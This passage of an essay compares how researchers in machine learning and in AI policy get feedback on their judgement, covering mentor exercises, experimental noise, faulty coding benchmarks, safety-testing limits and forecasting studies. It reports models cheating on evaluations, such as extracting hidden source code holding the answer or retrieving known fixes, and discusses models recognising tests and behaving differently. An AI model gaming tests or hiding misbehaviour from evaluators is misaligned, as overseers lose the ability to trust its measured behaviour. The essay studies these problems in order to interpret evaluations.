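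Other advocates work mostly in private. *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026) is by a co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, who had moved from technical safety research to governance two years earlier. About 70% of CeSIA's work consists of things like memos and letters for a single policymaker. The co-founder used to arrive at meetings with an urgent message, but came to believe that helping officials with their current problems builds more trust. The co-founder often doesn't know who brought about particular successes in AI governance.

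One commenter, who works on AI policy in France, doubts that CeSIA caused some of the outcomes it takes partial credit for. The commenter argues that invisible work has "no correction loop", because nobody criticises it or sees it fail, and nobody's reputation suffers. Perhaps only three or four people in the French executive matter for AI policy, so a poor briefing could make an official stop trusting every organisation in the field without any of them finding out why.

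Even the signals that advocates can count may mislead them. CeSIA studied its own LinkedIn posts and found that most of the likes came from people already in its community. CeSIA's co-founder also values seeing its recommendations appear word for word in official documents. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials adopt language they already find acceptable, so an organisation can get more of its wording adopted by adapting to officials instead of changing their minds. *The key bottleneck for effective AI governance* argues more generally that the feedback loops needed to develop solutions in AI safety are too long, too slow and "largely one-directional".

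### Learning from someone else's verdict

Real outcomes are slow to arrive, so people in both careers practise with substitutes for that feedback, most commonly a mentor's opinion. Olah suggests writing down a list of research ideas, having a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discussing the disagreements. A governance researcher near the end of a doctorate, who had spent two and a half years at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, similarly suggests writing out at least ten project ideas and having someone senior pick the best few. That researcher thinks 80% to 100% of a beginner's ideas are bad.

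A large ML experiment may take a month, whereas a mentor can comment on ten ideas in an hour, which one researcher calculates is about 7,000 times faster. At that rate, a learner could collect 153 verdicts in two long working days, but they would measure how well he predicts his mentor's judgment.

Suppose the mentor is right about 60% of yes-or-no questions and the learner comes to agree with her 80% of the time, with the disagreements falling at random. He is right when both are right, or when she is wrong and he disagrees:

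$$0.8\times0.6 + 0.2\times0.4 = 0.56$$

So he has gained most of her advantage over guessing without waiting for any outcomes. If she is only guessing, the same calculation gives 0.5, and he has learned nothing about the world. He agrees with her 80% of the time in both cases, so neither of them can tell from that figure whether she is guessing.

In Nanda's version of the exercise, the learner gets more out of each conversation. He predicts the mentor's answer and her reasons before asking, then paraphrases her reasoning until she agrees that he has understood it. Reasons are often easier to check than ratings. If the mentor says an experiment will fail because two effects can't be separated, the learner may be able to test that claim in an afternoon.

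For governance work, *Some exercises for developing good judgement* suggests finding a document about a proposed project on which respected people have left comments. The learner hides the comments, decides whether the project should happen as if the decision were hers, and then compares her answer with their comments. She can also repeat an investigation that a grantmaker has written up. Both exercises teach her to agree with reviewers or funders, who may never have found out whether the projects they liked did any good. The same notes recommend forecasting tournaments, which are scored against actual events, although the questions may have little in common with choosing a project.

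### Past cases and invented ones

A published paper can be a better check on a learner's judgment than a mentor. The learner reads why the researchers did the study, designs an experiment, then reads their method and guesses the result before looking, so he compares his guess with a measurement instead of an opinion. Opinions still affect which measurements he sees, because authors and reviewers choose what to publish, and a learner who practises only on published work may come to expect that most ideas succeed. Nanda also warns that many papers are flawed or wrong.

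Legislative histories allow a similar exercise. Someone could read Wagstaff's bill as the senators introduced it, predict whether it would get a companion in the House and in what form it would return in the next Congress, then check the public record. These questions are about what legislators did, so a person with little experience could practise on dozens of old bills in a month. Famous bills would be a poor sample, since most bills die without anyone writing about them.

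The exercise is much less reliable when the question is whether a law worked. 80,000 Hours cites the major opioid laws Congress passed in 2016 and 2018. Opioid deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws dealt mainly with prescription drugs while illegally produced fentanyl was driving the increase. A learner who had predicted failure might mark himself right, but the death figures don't show how many people would have died without the laws, so he would have to check his prediction against an analyst's interpretation.

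Tabletop exercises can cover events that have never happened. In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, participants act as governments and companies, and facilitators decide what their moves achieve. Players get real reactions from each other. Someone who proposes a treaty may discover that her rivals see it as a trick, which she might not have predicted alone. However, the rivals are not ministers and lose nothing if the game ends badly. The technology in the game behaves as the designers and facilitators think it would, so a player who becomes good at predicting their decisions has learned their beliefs about the future, most of which nobody can check yet.

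### Whose errors the learner inherits

Klein has long defended learning from cases that a person did not live through. He and Kahneman wrote that firefighting commanders built their stock of patterns from more than a decade of real and "virtual" experience. A commander who has never seen a floor collapse can learn the warning signs from one who has. Klein later helped develop ShadowBox, a training method in which trainees work through a scenario, rank the options at each decision point and compare their rankings and reasons with those of a panel of experts. Reading a project document with the comments hidden, then comparing one's own comments with them, works in much the same way.

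His argument matters most where first-hand cases are rare, as they are in AI legislation. Stories, old cases and rehearsals at least show newcomers what can go wrong. They also let newcomers practise thinking through a plan before committing to it, as the commanders did.

A second-hand lesson is only as reliable as the experience it came from. When firefighters pass on a warning about collapsing floors, somebody originally saw a floor collapse. A senior governance researcher who says that disclosure rules work better than licensing may have watched both in operation, or may have picked up the view from a supervisor who, like her, had seen neither. A newcomer can't tell which from how confident she sounds, but he can ask what she saw that led her to believe it.

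Two researchers disagreed with the advice to learn from mentors, and Olah included their comments in his note. Christian Szegedy said that most of the errors in his research came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that his best work was mostly on ideas that everybody had initially called useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov told students and junior researchers not to listen to their advisers at all, then joked that they could ignore his advice too. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in Szegedy's comment but warned of survivorship bias. People hear more often from researchers who ignored their mentors and succeeded than from those who did so and failed. The same bias can also make mentors look more helpful than they are, since students whose advisers steered them well are more likely to stay in the field and recommend having a mentor.

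Readers of the Oxford researcher's advice had a similar disagreement. One worried that ranking by senior people trains beginners to win their approval, and suggested that physicists had delayed the foundations of quantum computing for decades by telling students that questions about interpreting quantum mechanics were a waste of time. He offered this as an illustration, without data. An AI researcher replied that more than 95% of incoming doctoral students in AI at Berkeley have bad ideas, and predicted that over 80% of those who finished would call their early ideas significantly worse than their later ones. He may be right, but the graduates would be judging their early ideas with the taste their training had given them, so even a unanimous survey couldn't show that the training had improved their taste.

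A learner can test some of this by scoring the mentor too. He can keep her ratings and compare them with what happened to the ideas that somebody eventually tried, including those she rated badly. In ML, this could give him a small but informative record within a few years. A governance learner can score his mentor's predictions about which bills will pass, but her views on which laws are worth passing will be much harder to score. Olah also advises asking how one's own community has been wrong in the last few years, and making the best case for a neighbouring group with different taste. A newcomer can do this in either career without waiting for any outcome, but it is easier where the neighbouring group has published results that the first group did not expect.

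## What a machine-learning experiment tells the researcher

An ML researcher can check an opinion, her mentor's or her own, by running an experiment. Suppose she is fine-tuning a language model to write code, which means training an existing model a little further on examples of the task. She notices that some solutions in her training data contain bugs, and she hypothesizes that removing those solutions will produce a better model.

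The researcher trains two copies of the model. One learns from 10,000 solutions that she has filtered for bugs, and the other, the baseline, learns from 10,000 picked at random from the original data. She keeps the sets the same size so that a difference in scores can't come from one copy having seen more examples. On the same 500 coding questions, the baseline gets 60% right and the filtered copy gets 62%. She then repeats both runs with a new random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices, such as the order of the training examples.

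### How long each step takes

Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) also uses this common approximation. If her model has 7 billion parameters and her solutions total 10 million tokens, one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, would finish a run in about 18 minutes at 40% of its peak speed. By the same formula, training a 32-billion-parameter model from scratch on 6 trillion tokens would take 1,000 of these chips about 33 days. The other entries in this table are rough guesses.

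| Step | Small fine-tuning run | Large training run |
|---|---|---|
| Form a hypothesis and prepare the baseline | An hour to a few days | Weeks, mostly spent on smaller experiments |
| Train | 18 minutes on one chip | 33 days on 1,000 chips |
| Score on 500 questions | Minutes, or hours if each question takes many steps | The same |
| Repeat with a new seed | Another 18 minutes | Another 33 days, so usually nobody does |

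Because the two copies differ only in their data, the baseline shows roughly what would have happened without the filter, a counterfactual that the director of the advocacy group could never see. Holding everything else fixed does not always make a comparison fair, since a setting that suits one dataset may suit another less well. The copies' results can also differ by chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a fine-tuning project that had been comparing methods as though a repeated run would return the same score. When the team repeated a run with only the seed changed, the variation from training was about twice as large as the error bar that researchers usually quote.

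### How large the noise is

Our researcher's two-point gain amounts to ten questions out of 500. The standard error of a score is the typical amount by which it would change if she drew a different 500 questions of the same kind. If she treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the gap between them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40}{500}+\frac{0.62\times0.38}{500}}\approx 0.031$$

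or 3.1 percentage points. Her gap is therefore 2/3.1, or about 0.65 standard errors. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about half the time. Even if the filter really were worth two points, the filtered copy would come out behind in about a quarter of such comparisons. A researcher who scored her hunches on single comparisons like this one would record many of them the wrong way round, and would need about four times as many to find out whether she had any skill.

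She can do better by comparing the two copies question by question, since both answered the same ones. Questions that both got right or both got wrong are no evidence of which copy is better. Suppose they disagree on 50 questions, with the filtered copy right on 30 and the baseline right on 20. The standard error of the gap is then about √50/500, or 1.4 points, so her 2-point gain is 1.4 standard errors. If they disagreed on only 20 questions and split them 15 to 5, the same gain would be 2.2 standard errors, which passes the usual 5% test.

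Real models tend to disagree more than that, because the same model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise, as distinct from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. After comparing many pairs of models, Wang suggests as a rule of thumb that, on tests with one answer per question, the standard error of a paired gap is about the same as that of a single score. For our researcher this is 2.2 points, so pairing would raise her result from 0.65 to only about 0.9 standard errors.

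Pairing the questions and averaging several answers to each gives the larger improvement. Wang calculates that, without either technique, two models scoring around 50% on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, must differ by 11 points to pass the 5% test. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and adding averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. In another example, a gap between two training runs went from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors when Wang averaged the answers from five successive saved versions of each model. But averaging can't remove data noise. If the 500 questions happen to suit one model, that model will keep its advantage however often the researcher repeats the test.

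Repeating the test doesn't capture chance in the training either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts), reports a standard deviation of about five points between runs that differ only in their seed. With that much variation, confirming a five-point gain takes 16 seeds, a three-point gain takes 44 and a two-point gain takes about 99. The figures match the standard formula for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power:

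$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, δ is the gain, and n is the number of runs for each of the two methods. The researcher could do the 198 runs needed to detect a two-point gain in one night on eight chips. Repeating the large training run 198 times would take almost 18 years.

Her own runs may vary much less. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.7 to 1 point for 7-billion-parameter coding models, and about half a point or less for 32-billion-parameter ones. With a standard deviation of one point, the formula gives only about four runs of each method. Three seeds give a poor estimate of the spread, but the differences that interested the team were much larger. The spread also depends on the size of the test. In *SD-Search* (2026), the standard deviation across five seeds was 0.6 to 1 point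 on tests with more than 3,000 questions, and 2.2 to 2.8 points on one with 125.

The most careful measurements are of how much a finished model's score changes from one test to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested AI agents, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. They gave each agent the same 500 software problems ten times. An agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6 points, and scores still varied at the setting that is supposed to make a model's answers deterministic. Two attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few per cent of the text, and this small early difference led to a different strategy.

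Scores vary more by chance on small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on popular maths benchmarks with 20 seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on two tests of only 30 and 40 questions. It also re-examined several published methods for improving one small model, and their gains fell entirely within the range of scores that the original model got by chance. Gains were steadier from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples, as our researcher's does.

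The computer can affect the result. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw one model's score on the 30-question test vary by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. Anthropic found a six-point gap on a coding benchmark between the setups with the most and the least computing resources, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Published error bars often miss some of this variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

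Studies since 2019 have shown that reinforcement-learning results are sensitive to the random seed, and one team suggested in 2024 that reliable comparisons of these methods might take too much computing time to be feasible. Researchers know how to measure this noise and can usually do so for small experiments, but an unrepeated result looks just as definite as a repeated one.

### Whether small models predict large ones

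A 33-day training run takes too long to repeat a hundred times, so developers test ideas on small models and assume that the one that works best there will also work best at full size. They then usually train only one large model, so they have the problem of selective labels again.

Magnusson and colleagues trained models on each of 25 collections of training text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, so they had a large-model result for every collection. They used three seeds for each combination of collection and size, though at the smaller sizes they stopped the second and third runs early. Training the full set took about 820,000 H100 GPU hours. They could then take any two collections, see which produced the better small model, and check whether it also produced the better billion-parameter model.

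Experiments on models with 150 million parameters, each using about 2% of the computation of a large run, identified the right collection in about 80% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. This is good feedback by the standards of most professions, but 25 collections make 300 pairs, so about 60 choices would have been wrong. Some of those errors come from noise. Repeated runs of the billion-parameter models varied by up to two points, so the right answer was itself sometimes uncertain. Other errors occur because one collection overtakes another as the models grow, which a test at a single small size cannot detect. The team tried eight ways of extrapolating the trend across several sizes, but none did better with the same amount of computation.

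The reliability of the small models depended heavily on the test. They predicted results on an easy science test with a tiny fraction of the full computation, but were almost no help on one reading test until the experiment used nearly as much computation as the real run. Small models also get nearly every coding problem wrong, so their scores on two coding tests were little help in determining which data was better. When the team instead measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answer, they identified the better data for those tests about 80% of the time. This measure distinguishes near misses from hopeless attempts, which both score zero under the usual scoring.

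A researcher can find out in advance which tests are likely to be trustworthy. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) divided the spread of scores between different models by the noise within one training run. Tests with a higher ratio were much more likely to rank small and large models in the same order (a correlation of 0.79). They measured the noise from the last few saved versions of a single model, which requires no extra training. *What Broke & Why* warns against using variation within a run to decide how many seeds an experiment needs. Both can be right, because this variation can show which tests are noisier without showing how much separate runs differ.

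The 80% figure comes from choices between training datasets, scored mostly on multiple-choice questions, and the "large" models involved have a billion parameters, far fewer than the 32 billion in the example above. It doesn't show that a small experiment will predict the effect of a new training method on a leading company's next model. To show that, someone would have to train the expensive alternatives as well.

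### When the test is wrong

Fast and repeatable results can still mislead if the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects, and AI companies used it widely to compare how well their models could program. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each candidate problem. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported serious faults in the test.

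OpenAI had audited 138 problems that one of its models could not solve consistently, and judged that 82 of them (59.4%), or at least 16% of the whole test, had material flaws. Many had automatic checks that were too strict. One problem's checks required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks, which indicates that those tasks had been in the models' training data.

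Strict checks lower scores and memorised answers raise them. These faults probably distort our researcher's experiment less than they distort a comparison between companies. Her two copies start from the same model, so they have memorised the same answers and will fail many of the same broken questions. Questions that both copies have memorised, or that both fail, add nothing to the difference between their scores. Two companies' models may have seen different parts of the test, which would make the difference between their scores unreliable.

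OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken, and it retracts the recommendation. A score of 80.3% would mean that the best model had passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these tasks had checks so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass.

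Models also looked up the answers. Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, reported that in 63% of its successful solutions, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix rather than worked it out. When Cursor closed off the project histories and restricted internet access, that model's score fell from 87.1% to 73%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54%. Cursor has a commercial interest in how these models compare, but its own model's score fell further.

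Sometimes the result depends on a decision that no experiment can settle. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon": the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts:

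| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. The choice of rule can also change a ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that, under the standard rule, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. More runs would narrow the intervals but would not show which rule is right. The right rule depends on what the reader wants to know, since a model that finds a loophole has shown some ability, though not the one the task was meant to measure.

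### Why safety questions are harder

Experiments on some safety questions give feedback as fast as any in the field. A researcher can find out in an hour how often a model refuses a list of dangerous requests. It is harder to find out whether the model will behave the same way when it isn't being tested.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed the car's performance during the test. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, uses this case to argue that AI developers could do the same, and that models could also adapt to test conditions without anyone telling them to. According to the essay, there is already direct evidence that leading models can recognise an evaluation. METR likewise saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would outside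 the test, but the researcher can no longer assume that it does.

This makes good results difficult to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A developer who trains a model to behave better and then sees fewer violations may have fixed the problem or hidden it, so she may not notice whether her intuition about which training methods work is getting better or worse.

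Tests can also miss rare misbehaviour, even when the model does not detect that it is being tested. If it behaves well in 500 independent trials, a researcher can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than about 0.6% of the time. A million conversations could therefore contain about 6,000 failures. To lower that limit to one in 100,000, she would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble real use.

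Many safety researchers also want to know about systems that don't exist yet. Magnusson and colleagues could check their small models against the large ones they also trained, but nobody can train a future system to check an experiment on a present one. Even once that system is in use, information about its behavior may be poor. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* cites a March 2026 NIST report that found monitoring after release was much less developed than testing before it. On these questions, an ML researcher's feedback can be as poor as a policy practitioner's.

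### When agents run the experiments

AI agents can now do much of the work in an experiment like our researcher's, such as writing the filter, starting both runs and repeating them with new seeds overnight. This could improve her feedback a good deal, because people often skip tedious repeats and control runs. METR did not think GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, so people still have to decide which results to believe.

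When agents run experiments, the number of results can grow much faster than the time a researcher has to examine them. Suppose she used to run ten experiments a week and read some of the output from each. If agents now run 200, she may still have time to look closely at only ten. She also gets more false positives. Of 100 changes that have no effect, about five will pass a test at the 5% significance level by chance, and an agent that reports only its best results will report those five.

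Researchers can also use agents to check the output. Cursor found the copied fixes with an agent it built to read its models' attempts. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro compared agents with people. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which went through two separate reviews. One review, in which agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, counted 200 as broken. The other, in which five experienced engineers looked at each task, counted 249. Both companies were reporting on their own methods. Their results suggest that automated checking is already useful, though it missed some problems that people noticed.

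The largest difference was in tasks with lenient checks, which let an incomplete solution pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. A researcher who relies on agents should worry about this kind of error in particular, because it looks like a success and doesn't prompt her to read the record the way a failed run does. She would be more likely to catch it if she also read some records chosen at random.

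## Tests of whether ML researchers can predict results

Small ML experiments produce results quickly, and researchers can run many of them, so by Kahneman and Klein's two conditions they should learn to predict at least some results. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) points out that evaluations of AI-generated research ideas have mostly relied on opinions about the ideas. A proper test must compare researchers' predictions with measured results.

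### Twenty-five experts and 45 pairs

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave researchers descriptions of two ideas with the same goal and asked which would work better. For example, both ideas might be methods of jailbreaking a model, which means getting it to ignore its safety rules.

Wen and colleagues took the ideas from papers at leading AI conferences. Both ideas in a pair had results in the same paper, since differences in setup can make comparisons between papers unreliable. A language model summarised each idea without its results. Wen and colleagues counted the idea that did better on more of the benchmarks as the winner, and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. Students then checked the examples against the original papers, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5% over four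 rounds of cross-checking. The labels are therefore fairly accurate, but they don't distinguish narrow wins from large ones.

The 25 experts worked mainly in natural-language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with text. They had published an average of 18.6 papers each, and 68% had published on the topic they judged. Five experts covered each of five topics, such as reasoning or AI agents. They judged every pair on their topic and spent about nine minutes on each judgment.

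| Who predicted | Right, out of 45 | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% | 35% to 63% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% | Not meaningful, because of how the study chose them |
| Fine-tuned AI system | 29 | 64.4% | 50% to 77% |

Wen and colleagues built the system by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 other pairs and connecting it to a search tool for earlier papers. It was right on 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs, which the experts did not attempt. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* later appeared at NeurIPS, a major ML conference, with the same figures in its abstract.

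### How much 45 pairs can show

The experts' vote did no better than chance. But a group with a true accuracy of 60% would score 22 or fewer out of 45 about 9% of the time, while a group with 70% accuracy would do so less than once in 200 attempts. It is therefore very unlikely that the experts could predict these pairs well, but they could still have been modestly better than chance, like the colleague whose skill took 153 predictions to establish.

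The system's lead over the experts is uncertain too. The lead is seven pairs, or about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. But Wen and colleagues scored the system more strictly. It got credit for a pair only if it picked the same idea again after they swapped the order of the two, while the experts answered once.

The best experts' score of 60% is not evidence that any of them had skill, because Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic using the same answers they then scored. If five people guessed by tossing coins on nine pairs, the average number per topic, the best of the five would get about 6.2 right on average, or 69%.

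The experts also agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. An expert's answer matched the majority of a group of five 75.1% of the time, but that majority included the expert's own vote. If all five had answered by tossing a coin, they would have matched their own majority 69% of the time on average. The experts seem to have formed different, vague impressions from the descriptions.

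Wen and colleagues report that the experts often made the mistake of picking the more mathematically complex idea when it had lost. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) tested a similar preference as a rule on 18,438 pairs of ML solutions. Choosing the more complex solution was right 50.8% of the time, so complexity was nearly useless as a cue in that test.

### What the experts did not have

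The 45 pairs may have been unusually hard, so experts might do better on ordinary pairs. Wen and colleagues call them a challenging subset in their introduction, but when they describe the method they say only that they sampled 6 to 12 pairs per topic. The system's accuracy fell from 77% on the full set to 64.4% on these pairs, and chance alone would produce a fall that large only about 4% of the time.

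The ideas had also all appeared in published papers, either as the main contribution or as a comparison. Researchers reject many ideas that never get that far, and they may be much better at spotting a hopeless idea than at ranking two respectable ones. Published papers contain few hopeless ideas, so they provide little evidence about this.

The experts also had only nine minutes and a description, which left out things a researcher normally knows. A researcher knows her own code, remembers how the model responded to last week's changes, and can run a small pilot before committing to a prediction.

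AI models seem to predict results better when they can see the code. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how 269 changes would affect working ML programs on eight tasks from past data-science competitions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time but underestimated the large effects. The three strongest models did worse when they saw only the idea, though most of the differences were within the margin of error. The study included no human forecasters.

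Forecasts that are wrong about many individual ideas could still save researchers a lot of computing time by helping them choose which ideas to test. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for about half the variation in results (R² = 0.49). Using a simple statistical model, Bansal and colleagues calculate that the idea with the highest forecast would beat the average idea by 70% (√0.49) as much as the best available idea would.

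People with more context have scored well on a related task. In *SciΠvot* (2026), 13 PhD students and postdocs read the records of scientific projects that were new to them, with an AI assistant to explain the details, and chose between two research plans. They chose correctly in 182 of 248 cases (73.4%). A plan counted as correct if it matched a senior researcher's correction, whether or not it led to better results. The task therefore measures agreement with an experienced person, as do the exercises in which a learner predicts a mentor's ratings.

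### What the model learned from the record

If a model can pick winners from descriptions that omit the results, those descriptions must contain cues related to the results. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, the environment has some validity, and the experts either had not learned the cues or did not use them.

Practice is a likely reason, since the system trained on 6,000 pairs with the winner marked. A researcher who scored ten such comparisons a week would need more than eleven years to see as many. Without that training, GPT-4.1 picked the winner about 52% of the time. Training it on only the verdicts raised this to 77%, but training it to write out its reasoning first resulted in 48%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning, which GPT-4.1 had written itself, was often unsound.

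Some of the cues may be facts about publishing rather than machine learning. A paper usually reports that its own method beat the older ones, so a model could do well just by identifying the method the paper was promoting. Wen and colleagues tested for such shortcuts. Their system was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had, and adding the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas did not mislead it. They acknowledge that it may rely on some shortcut they did not find.

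They also tested the system on 33 pairs from an unpublished study in which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. It got 21 right (63.6%, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 78%). Each pair compared a new idea with its baseline, so the system's score should be compared with the score from always picking the baseline or always picking the new idea, whichever is higher. That score could be well above 50%.

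Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger collection of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark scores. They fine-tuned a model small enough to run with modest resources. It was right on 77.1% of 869 test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. An answer counted as right only if the model gave it with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. This study included no human forecasters either.

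The newer idea won 55% of the test pairs, the older one won 21%, and in the rest both ideas came from the same year. Always picking the newer idea, and guessing at random when both came from the same year, would be right 67% of the time, which is better than GPT-5 did. The models didn't see the dates, but an idea's description often reveals when it was proposed. The fine-tuned model had learned more than this rule, because it was also right on 70% of the pairs that the older idea won. It did much worse on recent papers from outside NLP, such as work on speech synthesis, where it and GPT-5 both scored about 46%.

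A researcher could likewise build a good record by always backing the newer method, and believe that she had taste. To check, she would need to look at her record on cases where the older method won. Present evidence gives little reason to trust an expert's quick choice between two plausible ideas from their descriptions. None of these studies gave people a few hundred scored pairs to practise on, so people might still be able to learn what the models learned.

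### Forecasting one's own experiments

A fairer test would have researchers forecast their own next experiments, with their code and earlier results in front of them. No large test of this kind seems to exist for people. *The Little Scientist* (2026) comes closest, with an AI agent that predicted a range for each score before running its own experiment. Depending on the setup, the score fell inside the range 32% to 61% of the time. In four of the five setups, most misses were below the range, which means the agent was too optimistic. Its forecasts did not improve during a run, even though it could see how the earlier ones had turned out.

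People may learn more than that agent did from the same record, but they can also mistake recognising a result for predicting it. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested 11 AI models on forecasting training runs. The strongest models could match settings to completed training curves with 82% to 86% accuracy, but when the test used the models' own forecasts of the curves to make the matches, accuracy was near chance. A researcher who finds a finished curve obvious may likewise have been unable to predict it, and she could check by writing down a prediction before the run.

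Forecasters who are often wrong can still be useful if they know which of their forecasts to trust. *SciPredict* (2026) tested experts in the natural sciences, who were right only about 20% of the time. They were right 80% of the time on questions they rated as feasible to predict and 5% of the time on those they rated infeasible, so they were good at judging which questions they could answer. Wen and colleagues asked their experts for a choice and a reason but not for a level of confidence, so their study doesn't show whether ML researchers are also good at this.

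### Designing experiments and reading the results

Much of research taste consists of deciding which experiment to run next and what to conclude from the results. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* with feedback from real experiments. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and assigned at least two to each of eight research tasks. An expert described an experiment in words, an AI agent wrote the code and ran it, and the expert read the report before designing the next one. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on one H100 chip.

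At least some experienced researchers guard against noise and confounding. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts behind the strongest human attempts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between repeated runs, then discarded any later single-run gain smaller than that variation. The experts also typically changed one thing at a time. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

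These habits didn't guarantee better results. The best model, Opus 5.5, used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Because no novices took part, the study can't show whether the experts learned their habits from years of feedback, from a supervisor or from reading.

Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with fast scoring and little noise. On four of the tasks, they hid the scoring method and the scores from two AI models, which then had to devise their own measures of progress, as researchers usually do. The models' efficiency roughly halved, though with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. No human expert attempted this version, which is closer to the conditions in which people have to decide whether a line of research is making progress.

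Jaffe and Sherburn had AI models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, some of which the experts had designed. The models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess that the score will be the same as last time and the limit set by random variation. If each expert's request had included one more line giving the score he or she expected, the study could also have measured the experts' forecasts on the same scale and supplied the missing test of human forecasts.

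## Early signals in policy work: staff, drafts and agencies

People who work on an AI bill get signals long before anyone knows what the law did. An aide reacts during a conversation, a new draft appears within weeks, and an agency may respond to their written comments within months. These are all proxy signals. People can learn a good deal about the policy process from them if they know what each one predicts.

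### What an aide's reaction predicts

An active advocate gets reactions from staff every week, but they are ambiguous because a friendly meeting can reflect politeness, interest or commitment. A polite aide thanks the advocate because courtesy is part of her job. An interested aide asks detailed questions, though she may be collecting arguments for her boss to use against the bill. A committed aide spends time or risks her reputation to help, for example by arranging a meeting with the legislator.

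Suppose a practitioner meets 100 aides, 20 of whom are willing to help. The figures in this table are invented, but they illustrate how much each reaction should change his estimate of whether an aide is willing to help.

| What the aide does | Willing aides who do it (of 20) | Unwilling aides who do it (of 80) | Chance that an aide who does it is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks him for a useful meeting | 18 | 64 | 22% |
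| Asks detailed questions | 15 | 30 | 33% |
| Arranges a meeting with the legislator | 8 | 2 | 80% |

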